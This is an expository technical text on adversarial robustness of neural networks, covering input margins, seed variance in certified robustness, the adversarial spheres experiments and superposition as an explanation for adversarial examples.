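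The two-neuron network f(x) = 1 − (x₁/2)² − x₂² has an ellipse as its boundary. For the data point (1, 0), the equations have four solutions: (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (1.33, ±0.75). Their distances from the data point are 1, 3 and 0.82, so the margin is 0.82. A gradient search that starts at the data point stays on the horizontal axis and returns a distance of 1.

The number of solutions, including complex ones, determines how much computation is needed. Let d be the degree of the activation and m the number of inputs or hidden neurons, whichever is smaller. A typical network with one hidden layer then has d + d(d − 1) + … + d(d − 1)^(m−1) solutions. If the activation squares its input, the total is only 2m. If it cubes its input, there are 45 solutions for m = 4 and over three million for m = 20. Depth also increases the number of solutions. With three inputs and a squaring activation, a network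 with one hidden layer of three neurons has 6 solutions, while one with layers of three, three and two neurons has 328.

Some networks are designed with a Lipschitz limit, which caps how fast the logits can change as the input changes. In Troxell and colleagues' version, each convolutional block multiplies the ∞-norm of any change to its input by at most a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, ten blocks reduce a change to at most 35% of its size. The logit margin from one forward pass then gives a certified radius. This radius is a lower bound, while an attack gives an upper bound, so comparing it with an attack's result on another network would favour the other network.

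In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies its own learned curve to a single number, and each neuron adds up the results. The curves are usually splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes interval bounds for KANs. The lower bound for a neuron adds up the lowest value of each curve over its input range, and the upper bound adds up the highest values. These bounds are exact for neurons in the first layer, since each input can vary independently within an ∞-norm ball, but they become loose in later layers.

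*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) replaces each curve with straight pieces and a bound on the error, then uses mixed-integer programming to bound the network's output. For a fixed total number of pieces, the method gives more pieces to the curves that contribute most to the final error. On KANs with 20 to 22,000 parameters, this produced consistently tighter bounds than giving every curve the same number of pieces. To certify a radius, an experimenter can apply the method to the difference between two logits and check that the difference stays positive throughout the ball.

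**Transformers.** A vision transformer takes pixels, so its input margin is directly comparable with that of a convolutional network. A language model takes tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with no inputs between them, so one option is to measure its margin in token edits. For a sequence of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 50, there are 490 ways to replace one token, about 108,000 to replace two and about 14 million to replace three. A computer can check all of these for a small model, so the margin is an exact whole number.

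The other option is to measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. This lets us use verifiers, and Troxell and colleagues measure changes to attention layers this way. But each model learns its own embeddings. Multiplying them all by 10 and dividing the weight matrices of a single attention layer by 10 leaves the layer's output unchanged, but makes every embedding distance ten times as large. Embedding distances therefore have the same problem as logit margins unless both models use the same fixed embeddings. Also, many points inside an embedding ball don't correspond to any token.

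A toy task can avoid this choice by giving the transformer vectors of numbers instead of tokens. If the attention layer also leaves out the softmax, its output is a cubic polynomial, and Alexandr and colleagues' method applies. With two input vectors of two numbers each, there are 17 to 39 solutions to check, depending on the sizes of the weight matrices.

### Are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks more robust?

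Whether KANs appear more robust than ordinary networks depends heavily on the design of the experiment. Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, matched the models by number of parameters. In their smallest fully connected pair, the KAN had 508,160 parameters and the ordinary network had 508,810. In their largest, the KAN had about 35.7 million and the ordinary network about 33.7 million. All the models trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) with the same optimiser. Under multi-step attacks, the small and medium KANs were less robust than the ordinary networks, but the large KANs were markedly more robust.

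Networks with the same number of parameters can still differ in other ways. The smallest KAN had 64 hidden neurons and the network matched to it had 640, because each connection in a KAN needs several parameters. The distances were also measured only with attacks, which may work better on one architecture than on the other. Meymani and Razavi-Far describe a 2024 MNIST study in which the ranking reversed when the attack changed. An ordinary network was the most robust under the fast gradient sign method but among the least robust under PGD, where two KAN variants were the most robust. Heiderich et al. (2025), in *Training and Verifying Robust Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, found that KANs, like ordinary networks, were vulnerable to attacks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

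*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks as Implicit Regularizers* (2026), a study of star classification, has a better set of controls. It compares a KAN with 8,148 parameters to ordinary networks that include a baseline with 4,803, a larger one with 17,795, one with explicit regularisation and one trained on noisy data. Each control tests a different explanation for any advantage the KAN might have. However, the study measures robustness to random noise rather than the distance to the nearest error, and the baseline trained for 50 epochs while the KAN trained for 200. The stated reason is that the baseline's validation loss levels off by epoch 30. That would not justify unequal training in a comparison of margins, because the decision boundary can keep moving long after the loss is low.

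### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

Two networks with the same architecture and training method can also have different margins, because the random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured the seed's effect by training ten small four-layer residual networks on MNIST and another ten to detect frost in images of Mars. Within each group, only the seed differed. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images.

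They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust in the ∞-norm. The spread is the standard deviation across the ten seeds.

| Dataset | Spread in accuracy | ε | Mean proved robust | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.057 | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.057 | 0.007 | 54.3 | **28.9** |
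| MNIST | 0.057 | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars | 0.198 | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars | 0.198 | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars | 0.198 | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

On MNIST, the gap between the best and worst seeds reached 83 points, although all ten networks had almost the same accuracy. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that propose ways to improve certified robustness. The largest gain in each was between 2 and 10 points, and none reported a confidence interval.

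To test whether differences in robustness between seeds carry over to new images, they split the 100 images into halves and compared the networks' scores on each. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On the Mars images it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, depending on ε. The low values are weak evidence that the differences fail to carry over, because with ten networks a measured correlation of 0.311 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.8. Chance variation on 50 images can also shift a score by up to about 7 points, which is more than the spread between the Mars networks at most values of ε.

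The 28.9-point spread also needs careful interpretation, because it comes from a single architecture and ten seeds, and Le and Cao describe the work as preliminary. It is also the largest value in the table, at an ε where the curve is very steep. Between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, the mean falls by 59 points, or about 30 points for each 0.001. If a new seed mainly shifts the curve along the ε axis, a spread of 28.9 points corresponds to about 0.001 in the radius, or 14% of 0.007. The same calculation for the Mars networks, using the drop from 48.4% at ε = 0.0008 to 39.1% at 0.0009, also gives about 14%. The radius may therefore vary by about the same proportion in both groups.

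The spread may not reflect differences in input margin, because some seeds may produce networks that are harder to verify. Le and Cao count proofs completed within five minutes and don't separate the remaining images into genuine errors and timeouts. On the small MNIST network that Carlini and colleagues checked exactly, the nearest errors were 0.038 away on average, more than five times 0.007. That was a different network, but it suggests that many of the unproved images here were timeouts. Running PGD on the same images would help settle this. Le and Cao also normalised the images and don't state whether ε applies before or after that step, so their radii are hard to compare with other results.

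Other kinds of training can give much smaller spreads. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports robust accuracies of 61% to 66% for four adversarial training methods, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three seeds. These accuracies were measured with attacks, so timeouts could not affect them. Le and Cao's networks had no robust training, so we can't conclude from their spread that the gains in the 11 surveyed papers are due to chance.

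### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose two architectures have the same spread σ across seeds, and their true averages differ by Δ. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each architecture needs about

15.7 × (σ/Δ)² seeds

| True difference | Seeds per architecture, σ = 28.9 | Seeds per architecture, σ = 11.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 525 | 88 |
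| 10 points | 132 | 22 |
| 20 points | 33 | 6 |
| 30 points | 15 | 3 |

The smallest numbers should be one or two higher, because the experimenter also has to estimate σ. With ten seeds per architecture and a spread of 28.9, the experimenter could reliably detect only differences above about 36 points. Testing more images would hardly help, because the high correlation between the two halves on MNIST shows that the variation comes from the networks, not the choice of images.

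Training 132 copies of a large image model is rarely affordable, but a network with a few dozen neurons may train in seconds. A pilot run with about ten seeds gives a first estimate of σ for the task. The experimenter should then fix the number of seeds before comparing the architectures, and include every seed in the results. Picking the best seed for each architecture would favor whichever architecture was trained with more seeds.

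Reporting the full curve of robust accuracy against ε for each seed avoids choosing a single ε. The horizontal distance between curves shows the difference in radius, however steep they are. If some points have no exact radius, each seed needs two curves, one from proofs and one from attacks. If these are far apart, much of the apparent variation could come from the verifier.

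## A worked case: two concentric spheres

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used the two-sphere task to test an explanation of adversarial examples that doesn't depend on network architecture. They argued that in high dimensions, any classifier that mislabels even a small constant share of the data must have an error close to most data points. If that also holds for photographs, no change of architecture can make a classifier robust without removing almost all of its ordinary errors.

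### Searching only on the spheres

The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, so the attainable margin is 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues wanted to test the view, common at the time, that adversarial examples lie away from the data, in regions that training never covers. They needed an attack that visits only genuine data points, so they used projected gradient descent with the rescaling step that keeps each attacked point on its own sphere. Every point the search visits is therefore as likely to occur in the data as any other point on that sphere.

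The first network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons and trained on 50 million fresh points. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, half from each sphere. The search still found errors on the spheres, at a mean distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points are about 1.25 apart.

The nearest misclassified input may lie off the spheres, so the figure of 0.18 is not an input margin. When Gilmer and colleagues searched the space between the spheres, they found inputs that the network labelled as outer at a mean distance of 0.08 from points on the inner sphere. The mean input margin on the inner sphere is therefore at most 0.08, about half of what is attainable.

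Plots of the decision boundary show why random testing missed these errors. In a two-dimensional slice along random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle of radius 1.15. In a slice through two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the entire outer circle as part of the inner sphere.

### A network whose errors can be read from its coefficients

The whole boundary of a ReLU network in 500 dimensions is hard to describe, so Gilmer and colleagues also trained a quadratic network. It has one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, which have no biases and square their inputs. The output neuron multiplies the sum of the squares by a number w and adds a bias b.

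Rotating the coordinate axes to suit the weights turns the decision boundary into

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z values are the input's coordinates along the new axes. Each α equals −ws²/b, where s is one of the singular values of the weight matrix (the factors by which it stretches its input along these axes). The boundary is an ellipsoid that extends 1/√α from the centre along each axis.

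The network labels both spheres perfectly if the ellipsoid's extent along every axis is between 1 and 1.3, so every α must lie between 0.592 and 1. An α of 1.1 gives an extent of only 0.953, which leaves part of the inner sphere outside the ellipsoid and therefore misclassified. For a perfect network, the α values also determine the exact smallest input margin, which is the smaller of the shortest extent minus 1 and 1.3 minus the longest extent. The largest attainable margin is 0.15, which requires every α to be 0.756.

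With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range. With a fixed set of one million, most coefficients did not, although testing on 20 million random points again found no errors.

The published figures for this second network are inconsistent. The text of the paper's first version reports that 394 of the 500 coefficients were wrong and estimates an error rate of about 10⁻¹¹. The text of the later version, retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, gives 325 and 10⁻²⁰, but one of its figure captions still gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. The caption may be left over from the first version. The older pair is easier to rely on because it appears in both versions. With either pair, most of the coefficients are wrong and errors are extremely rare.

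A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the left-hand side of the equation is about 0.8 and the label is correct. An error requires more than three-quarters of the squared length to fall in the second group. By the normal approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use, fewer than one in a trillion random points meet this condition. But an attacker can move a typical point to the three-quarters threshold by rotating it 15 degrees, a distance of only 0.26.

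Training can also spoil a perfect boundary. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with every coefficient in the correct range. After 1,000 training steps, the search could again find errors on the spheres. The average loss on test data kept falling while the worst-case loss rose sharply. Training minimizes the average loss, and in high dimensions errors this rare barely change it.

### Why rare errors are close to most points

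The theorem asks how far a random point on the inner sphere can be, on average, from the nearest error, if the classifier mislabels a share μ of that sphere. The argument has three steps:

1. **The best shape for the errors is a cap.** A cap is the part of a sphere beyond a flat cut. By an isoperimetric inequality that Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977, no other set of the same size is farther from a random point on average. The distance to a cap is therefore an upper bound for every possible set of errors, however complicated.
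2. **In high dimensions, even a small cap starts near the middle.** The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so in n dimensions each coordinate is typically about 1/√n. Its distribution is close to normal. A cap that covers a share μ therefore starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.
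3. **Most points have a height near zero.** To reach the cap, a typical point has to rise by about the height at which the cap starts.

For small μ, this gives

mean distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

The proof in the first version has an extra factor of √2, which isn't needed when the distances are small.

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the bound on the average distance to the nearest error is 2.33/22.4 = 0.104. Doubling that distance to 0.208 requires Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) to be 4.65, which corresponds to an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, roughly 6,000 times lower. On a circle, by contrast, errors that cover 1% of the circumference can be more than 1.2 away on average.

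| Share of the inner sphere misclassified | Largest mean distance, 500 dimensions | Largest mean distance, 5,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.033 |
| 0.1% | 0.138 | 0.044 |
| 0.01% | 0.166 | 0.053 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.067 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.268 | 0.085 |

Trained networks could still do much worse than the bound, so Gilmer and colleagues tested three: the small ReLU network, the quadratic network and a ReLU network with eight layers and over 29 million parameters. They trained each on amounts of data ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and measured it at several stages. All three stayed close to the bound, as if their errors formed a single cap. The measured distances come from searches that started at 100 random points, so they are upper bounds on the true distances, and the networks may be further from the theoretical limit than they appear.

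This comparison covers only networks with enough errors to count. The ReLU network with no observed errors fits the theory less well, because its errors are closer than the geometry requires. Zero errors on 10 million inner points imply, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 3 in 10 million, and at that rate the upper bound on mean distance is at least 0.22. A cap at a mean distance of 0.18 would cover about 3 in 100,000 of the inner sphere, so nearly 300 of the test points would have fallen inside it.

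The theorem also limits the input margin only when errors are fairly common. At an error rate of 0.04%, the bound reaches 0.15, but the mean input margin can't exceed 0.15 anyway because of the gap between the spheres. The same ReLU network has a far lower error rate, so its mean input margin of at most 0.08 on the inner sphere must have some other cause.

### Does a classifier have to make errors at all?

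The bound doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors on the spheres. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, give the example of a boundary halfway between the spheres. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) is therefore wrong to say the spheres result shows that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. The quadratic network trained on unlimited data is also a counterexample, because it makes no errors on the spheres.

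Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that removing the last errors may take a much larger network than making errors very rare. A quadratic network with 1,000 hidden neurons can't be perfect on 2,000-dimensional inputs, because it ignores at least half of the directions. In their experiment, such a network still had estimated error rates of only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. On this view, given the theorem, explaining why networks are fragile comes down to explaining why a few errors remain.

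One answer is that nothing in an ordinary network's design makes its output depend only on the input's length. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, observe that if a model's output stays the same when its input is rotated, one training point from each sphere is enough for it to label both spheres perfectly and have no adversarial examples on them. But the designer has to know the symmetry in advance and build it into the model, and nobody has a complete list of the changes that leave a photograph's content the same.

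*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that does not build in the symmetry. It uses the distances between random points, which hardly vary in high dimensions. Two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point about 1.64, and two outer points about 1.84. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails here because a new outer point is usually closer to the inner training points than to the outer ones.

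Garg and colleagues instead link every pair of points less than √2 + 2ε apart, where ε is an eighth of the gap between the radii. For these spheres, ε is 0.0375 and the threshold is 1.49. The inner points form one tightly linked cluster, and the outer points have no links. Moving a new point by ε doesn't change this pattern. The eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links, turn the pattern into features that a linear classifier can use to separate the spheres.

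They prove that these features are constant on each sphere and robust at ε, except on a share of points that shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. This is consistent with the isoperimetric bound. If the error rate is e^(−cn) for some constant c, then Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is about √(2cn), and dividing by √n leaves √(2c), which doesn't depend on the dimension. Nearby errors are unavoidable when the error rate stays fixed as the dimension grows, but they can be avoided when it falls exponentially.

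The guarantee covers only a quarter of the attainable margin and applies to very high dimensions. In 500 dimensions, about 0.7% of the pairs on the inner sphere are farther apart than the threshold, so the cluster is not fully linked. Garg and colleagues ran their main experiments on MNIST, so their results can't be compared directly with those of a network trained in the usual way on the spheres.

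Głuch and Urbanke take any accurate classifier and make it more robust. They divide the space at random into cells smaller than the gap between the classes, and give each cell the label that the original classifier gives most often to the data in it. Most points are then some distance from the edge of their cell. On the spheres, however, the distance they can guarantee is proportional to 1/n, which shrinks faster than the 1/√n in the isoperimetric bound.

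### Later experiments on the spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a different failure while studying why networks do well on new data. They used radii of 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons on up to about 65,000 points. The test error was small and fell as the training set grew. They then moved every training point straight across the gap to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. Even with about 60,000 training points, the network misclassified all of the moved points, although each was an ordinary point of its new class. The boundary had bulged past the opposite sphere around each training point.

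Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced this failure to the bias in the output layer. In a ReLU network with no biases, scaling an input by 1.1 also scales the output by 1.1, so the output's sign stays the same. The network therefore gives a training point and its copy on the other sphere the same label, and one label must be wrong. An output bias lets the network respond to length, but if the bias is small, the network fits the training points mostly by their direction.

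Bachmann and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, the moved training points are either all wrong, right for one class only, or all right, with abrupt jumps between these outcomes as the training set grows. Experiments with 100-dimensional spheres matched the predicted jumps. Starting training with a larger output bias removed the failure without extra data, including in a network of ordinary width. They attribute the failure to a dataset in which only a point's length determines its class, and conclude that it doesn't carry over directly to other datasets. Their remedy concerns only the moved training points, so it doesn't show whether a larger bias would push the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found farther away.

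*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* uses the original radii and 500 dimensions to show that one kind of attack can miss half of a classifier's failures. Its classifier measures an input's length from all but 10 of its coordinates and labels almost every random point correctly. An attacker can move an outer point along its sphere until enough of its length lies in the ignored coordinates for the classifier to give it the inner label. If the threshold is halfway between the typical measured lengths, this takes a move of about 0.47. The same attack never works on the inner sphere, because the measured length can't exceed the true length. There, the attacker can instead increase the size of the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, which changes its true class but not the classifier's label.

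Other researchers have used easier versions of the task. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) used two dimensions and removed two opposite quadrants from the training data. An ordinary network's boundary flattened in the gaps, while the boundary of a network with 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations stayed rounder. This comparison is only visual, and it doesn't establish a difference in margin in high dimensions. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) compared ordinary, adversarial and certified training on spheres in 10 dimensions, with only 500 training points. Ten dimensions are too few for the effect that Gilmer and colleagues studied, but a network trained on so few points can still fail because it has seen too little of each sphere.

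### Are images shaped like a sphere?

The isoperimetric bound assumes that data are spread evenly over a sphere, and results differ for other shapes. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes theorems in which the classes themselves divide a single sphere, ball or cube. If two classes each occupy half of a 500-dimensional sphere of radius 1, a random point is on average only 0.036 from the other class, so even a perfect classifier is fragile. The two-sphere task avoids this problem because its classes have a gap between them.

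Data can also be concentrated in small regions. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on a sphere in 100 dimensions, where a classifier becomes quite robust once both classes occupy small parts of the sphere. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, adversarial examples are avoidable only if the volume each class occupies shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Photographs may well meet this condition, since almost all random arrangements of pixels look like noise.

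*From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that the sphere result alone likely doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice. Real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and they may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the analogy on MNIST by constructing a set of errors as far as possible from most images. On a sphere, the data varies equally in every direction, so all caps of the same size are equally far away. MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others, so the researchers made a flat cut across the direction of greatest variation, with 1% of the images beyond it. The mean 2-norm distance from an image to this region was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had a mean distance of only 1.3 to its nearest errors, so its errors were about five times closer than its error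 rate required. A network from another group, with an error rate of 1.4%, had an estimated mean distance of 5.0.

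## Testing an explanation: features that share dimensions

The spheres experiment tested whether the shape of the data could cause adversarial examples. Another explanation is that they come from how the network stores information. A hidden layer of 20 neurons may have to represent far more than 20 properties of the input, called features. It can do this by giving the features overlapping directions in its 20-dimensional space, which is known as superposition. Each feature's value then leaks slightly into the others, and an attacker may be able to exploit this.

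### How small overlaps add up

Suppose each feature has a direction of length 1, and the hidden layer holds the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction. If all the directions are perpendicular, the result is exactly the feature's value. Otherwise it also includes interference, which is the sum of the other features' values, each multiplied by that feature's overlap with this one (the dot product of their directions).

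At most 20 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 20 dimensions. With 100 directions, even the best arrangement leaves a typical overlap of about 0.2. If a target feature's overlap with each of the other 99 is 0.2 or −0.2, an attacker can change each of the 99 by 0.05, upwards where the overlap is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change moves the target's reading by only 0.01, but together they move it by 0.99, even though the target feature itself hasn't changed. The whole change has a 2-norm of about 0.5.

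With random signs, the reading would move by only about 0.1. Interference is also small on ordinary inputs if the features are sparse, meaning most are zero on any one input. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can then remove much of the remaining interference. This explanation is the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues plus a specific claim about where the many small weights come from.

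### Networks that copy their input

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in small networks that try to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a narrow hidden layer. The network computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W compresses the n input features into m hidden units and its transpose Wᵀ expands them again. The features have the same distribution as independent inputs in the argmax task, and the experimenter can again set the sparsity. Training minimises the squared difference between x′ and x.

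When the features are dense, the network stores only as many as it has hidden units. As the features become sparser, it stores more, at first in antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. The row of WᵀW that computes the output for the first feature changes from (1, 0, 0, 0, …) to something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and the small entries let an attacker change that output by perturbing the other features. More training data may not remove this vulnerability, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse data.

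Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks of up to 10% of the average input length in the 2-norm. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold and closely followed the number of features per hidden unit. They hesitated to say how much of this applies to real networks.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, lowering the share of active features from 100% to 10%. To measure superposition, they divided the sum of the squared weights by the number of hidden units. This gives the approximate number of stored features per hidden unit, because a stored feature's direction has a length of about 1. Their attack adds a little noise to avoid gradient masking, then takes one gradient step.

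Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the networks used antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but one likely reason is that each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, with an overlap of −1. Raising one feature lowers the other's reading, and the ReLU sets negative readings to zero. Features per unit is therefore an incomplete measure, because the arrangement of the directions also matters.

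These networks have no classes, so they have no decision boundary and no input margin. The experiments compare how much an attack of a given relative size increases the reconstruction error in networks with and without superposition. A classifier can tolerate a large error in a feature if the correct class still has the highest score, so these results can't be converted into input margins.

### What else changes with sparsity

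Sparsity is an indirect way to control superposition because it also changes the data. When the share of active features falls from 100% to 10%, the typical input length falls from about 5.8 to 1.8, so an attack limited to 10% of that length shrinks from 0.58 to 0.18. The network also stores more features, so an attacker has more outputs to corrupt.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the test data changes, but they expect this to hide part of the effect, since fewer active features leave more ReLUs off, which blocks more of the attack. They also trained networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, this adversarial training lowered vulnerability and the number of features per unit. In the networks they compared directly, it also halved the average interference.

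This result shows that training for robustness can reduce superposition, but it is weaker evidence that reducing superposition improves robustness. Adversarial training targets vulnerability directly, so the gain in robustness need not come from the lower superposition. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, which suggests that something else had changed. Gorton and Lewis suspect it was the arrangement of the features.

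Elimadi (*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, 2026) used the same 100-feature network to examine which features adversarial training removes. He multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels he tested, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small features. At the two highest sparsity levels, ordinary training kept all 100.

The sizes he chose make this outcome hard to avoid. Under his rule for generating data, the attack is roughly five to eight times the size of an active small feature, so it can create or erase any of these features. The training target is still the unaltered input, so storing them mostly adds error. The experiment shows how superposition can fall in such a case, but the features the model drops are ones the attack had already made useless.

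### A classifier with too few dimensions

A cleaner test would keep the data fixed and vary the room in the hidden layer. Stevinson and colleagues come closer to this with their argmax task, in which the correct class is the one whose block of inputs has the largest sum. Their network is linear:

h = W_e x, z = W_d h

Here h has m entries, z has one logit for each of the k classes, and m is usually smaller than k. Row w_c of W_d maps h to the logit for class c.

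To find the best attack from the correct class s to a target class t, consider the lead of t over s, which is (w_t − w_s)·W_e x. A change δ in the input adds δ·g to this lead, where

g = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

As for any linear score, the best change in the 2-norm points along the weights, which here are g.

The trained networks map inputs of class i to almost the same direction in the hidden layer as w_i, so the attack changes each of these inputs in proportion to w_i·(w_t − w_s). If the class directions are perpendicular, this product is zero for every class except s and t. If they overlap, the attack also changes inputs from other classes, which don't affect whether s or t truly has the larger sum.

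The arrangement again matters as much as the amount of compression. Stevinson and colleagues compare two networks that each fit three classes into two dimensions. Both use the directions (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2, but the direction for class 3 is (0.71, 0.71) in network A and (0.71, −0.71) in network B. An attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the third input in A but changes it strongly in B.

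This doesn't make A safer. At the input (0.3, 0.8, 0), class 2 is correct and the attainable margin is 0.354 in the 2-norm. If each network reads and writes along the same directions, B has an input margin of 0.25 and A has one of 0.027. In A, the direction of class 3 lies between the other two, so class 3 has a logit of 0.78, close to the correct class's 0.80.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted direction with the changes that PGD found at ε = 0.2. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions averaged zero. SPSA, which doesn't use exact gradients, also found changes close to the prediction, with similarities of 0.86 and 0.79 for the two larger networks.

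The formula for g holds for every linear network, whether or not its features overlap, and g is the gradient that PGD follows. The close match in these figures therefore confirms that the attack works as the algebra predicts, but it doesn't show that the network would have been robust without the overlap.

Experiments that change the geometry address that question better. When the hidden layer had as many neurons as there were classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's label without also changing the true class. In another experiment, the researchers kept one class direction perpendicular to the rest during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

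They also measured robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 for different degrees of crowding.

| Classes per hidden neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden neurons | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 hidden neurons | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Crowding and the number of classes both increase along each row, but the number of classes alone can't explain why the network with ten classes and five neurons has a robust accuracy of 87.2% while the one with eight classes and two neurons has 11.1%. The 92.0% for five classes and five neurons seems to conflict with the 1,000 failed attacks. The network may have mislabelled some points from the start, or the accuracy figure may include points whose true class the attack changed.

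### Why attacks transfer

The same account predicts when an attack on one network will fool another. If every direction in a network is rotated by the same amount, all the dot products stay the same, and so does the best attack. Two networks should therefore share attacks when their features are arranged the same way, even if their weights differ.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to be active together. In each condition they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed. They measured similarity as the correlation between the two networks' lists of cosines, with one cosine for each pair of classes. The similarity figures below are for networks with six classes and two hidden neurons.

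| Inputs active together | Similarity of geometry | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours in a cycle | **0.92** | **98%** |

With independent inputs, each network can arrange its features differently, while the cyclic pattern makes nearly all of them use the same arrangement. This is good evidence that shared geometry controls transfer in the toy task. The training data differs between conditions, but both networks in each pair learned from the same kind of data, so similar data alone doesn't produce transfer.

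### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then placed a linear bottleneck just before the last layer of several image classifiers, including vision transformers for CIFAR-10. For each successful attack, they measured how much it changed each class's logit and compared these changes with the pattern predicted from the class directions. They left the original and target classes out of the comparison because those would match automatically. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the logit for ship and lowered the one for horse, as predicted.

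| Bottleneck neurons (10 classes) | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 2/255 | Correlation with predicted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | **0.89** |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The high correlation at two neurons comes partly from the geometry. All ten logits depend on a hidden layer with only two numbers, and a successful attack has to move those numbers in roughly the direction that favours the target over the original class. That movement also determines how the other eight logits change.

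Giving each class its own dimension removed the adversarial examples in the toy task, but here it left the network about as fragile as before. The attack succeeded on about 80% of the images that the network labelled correctly with two neurons, and 85% with ten.

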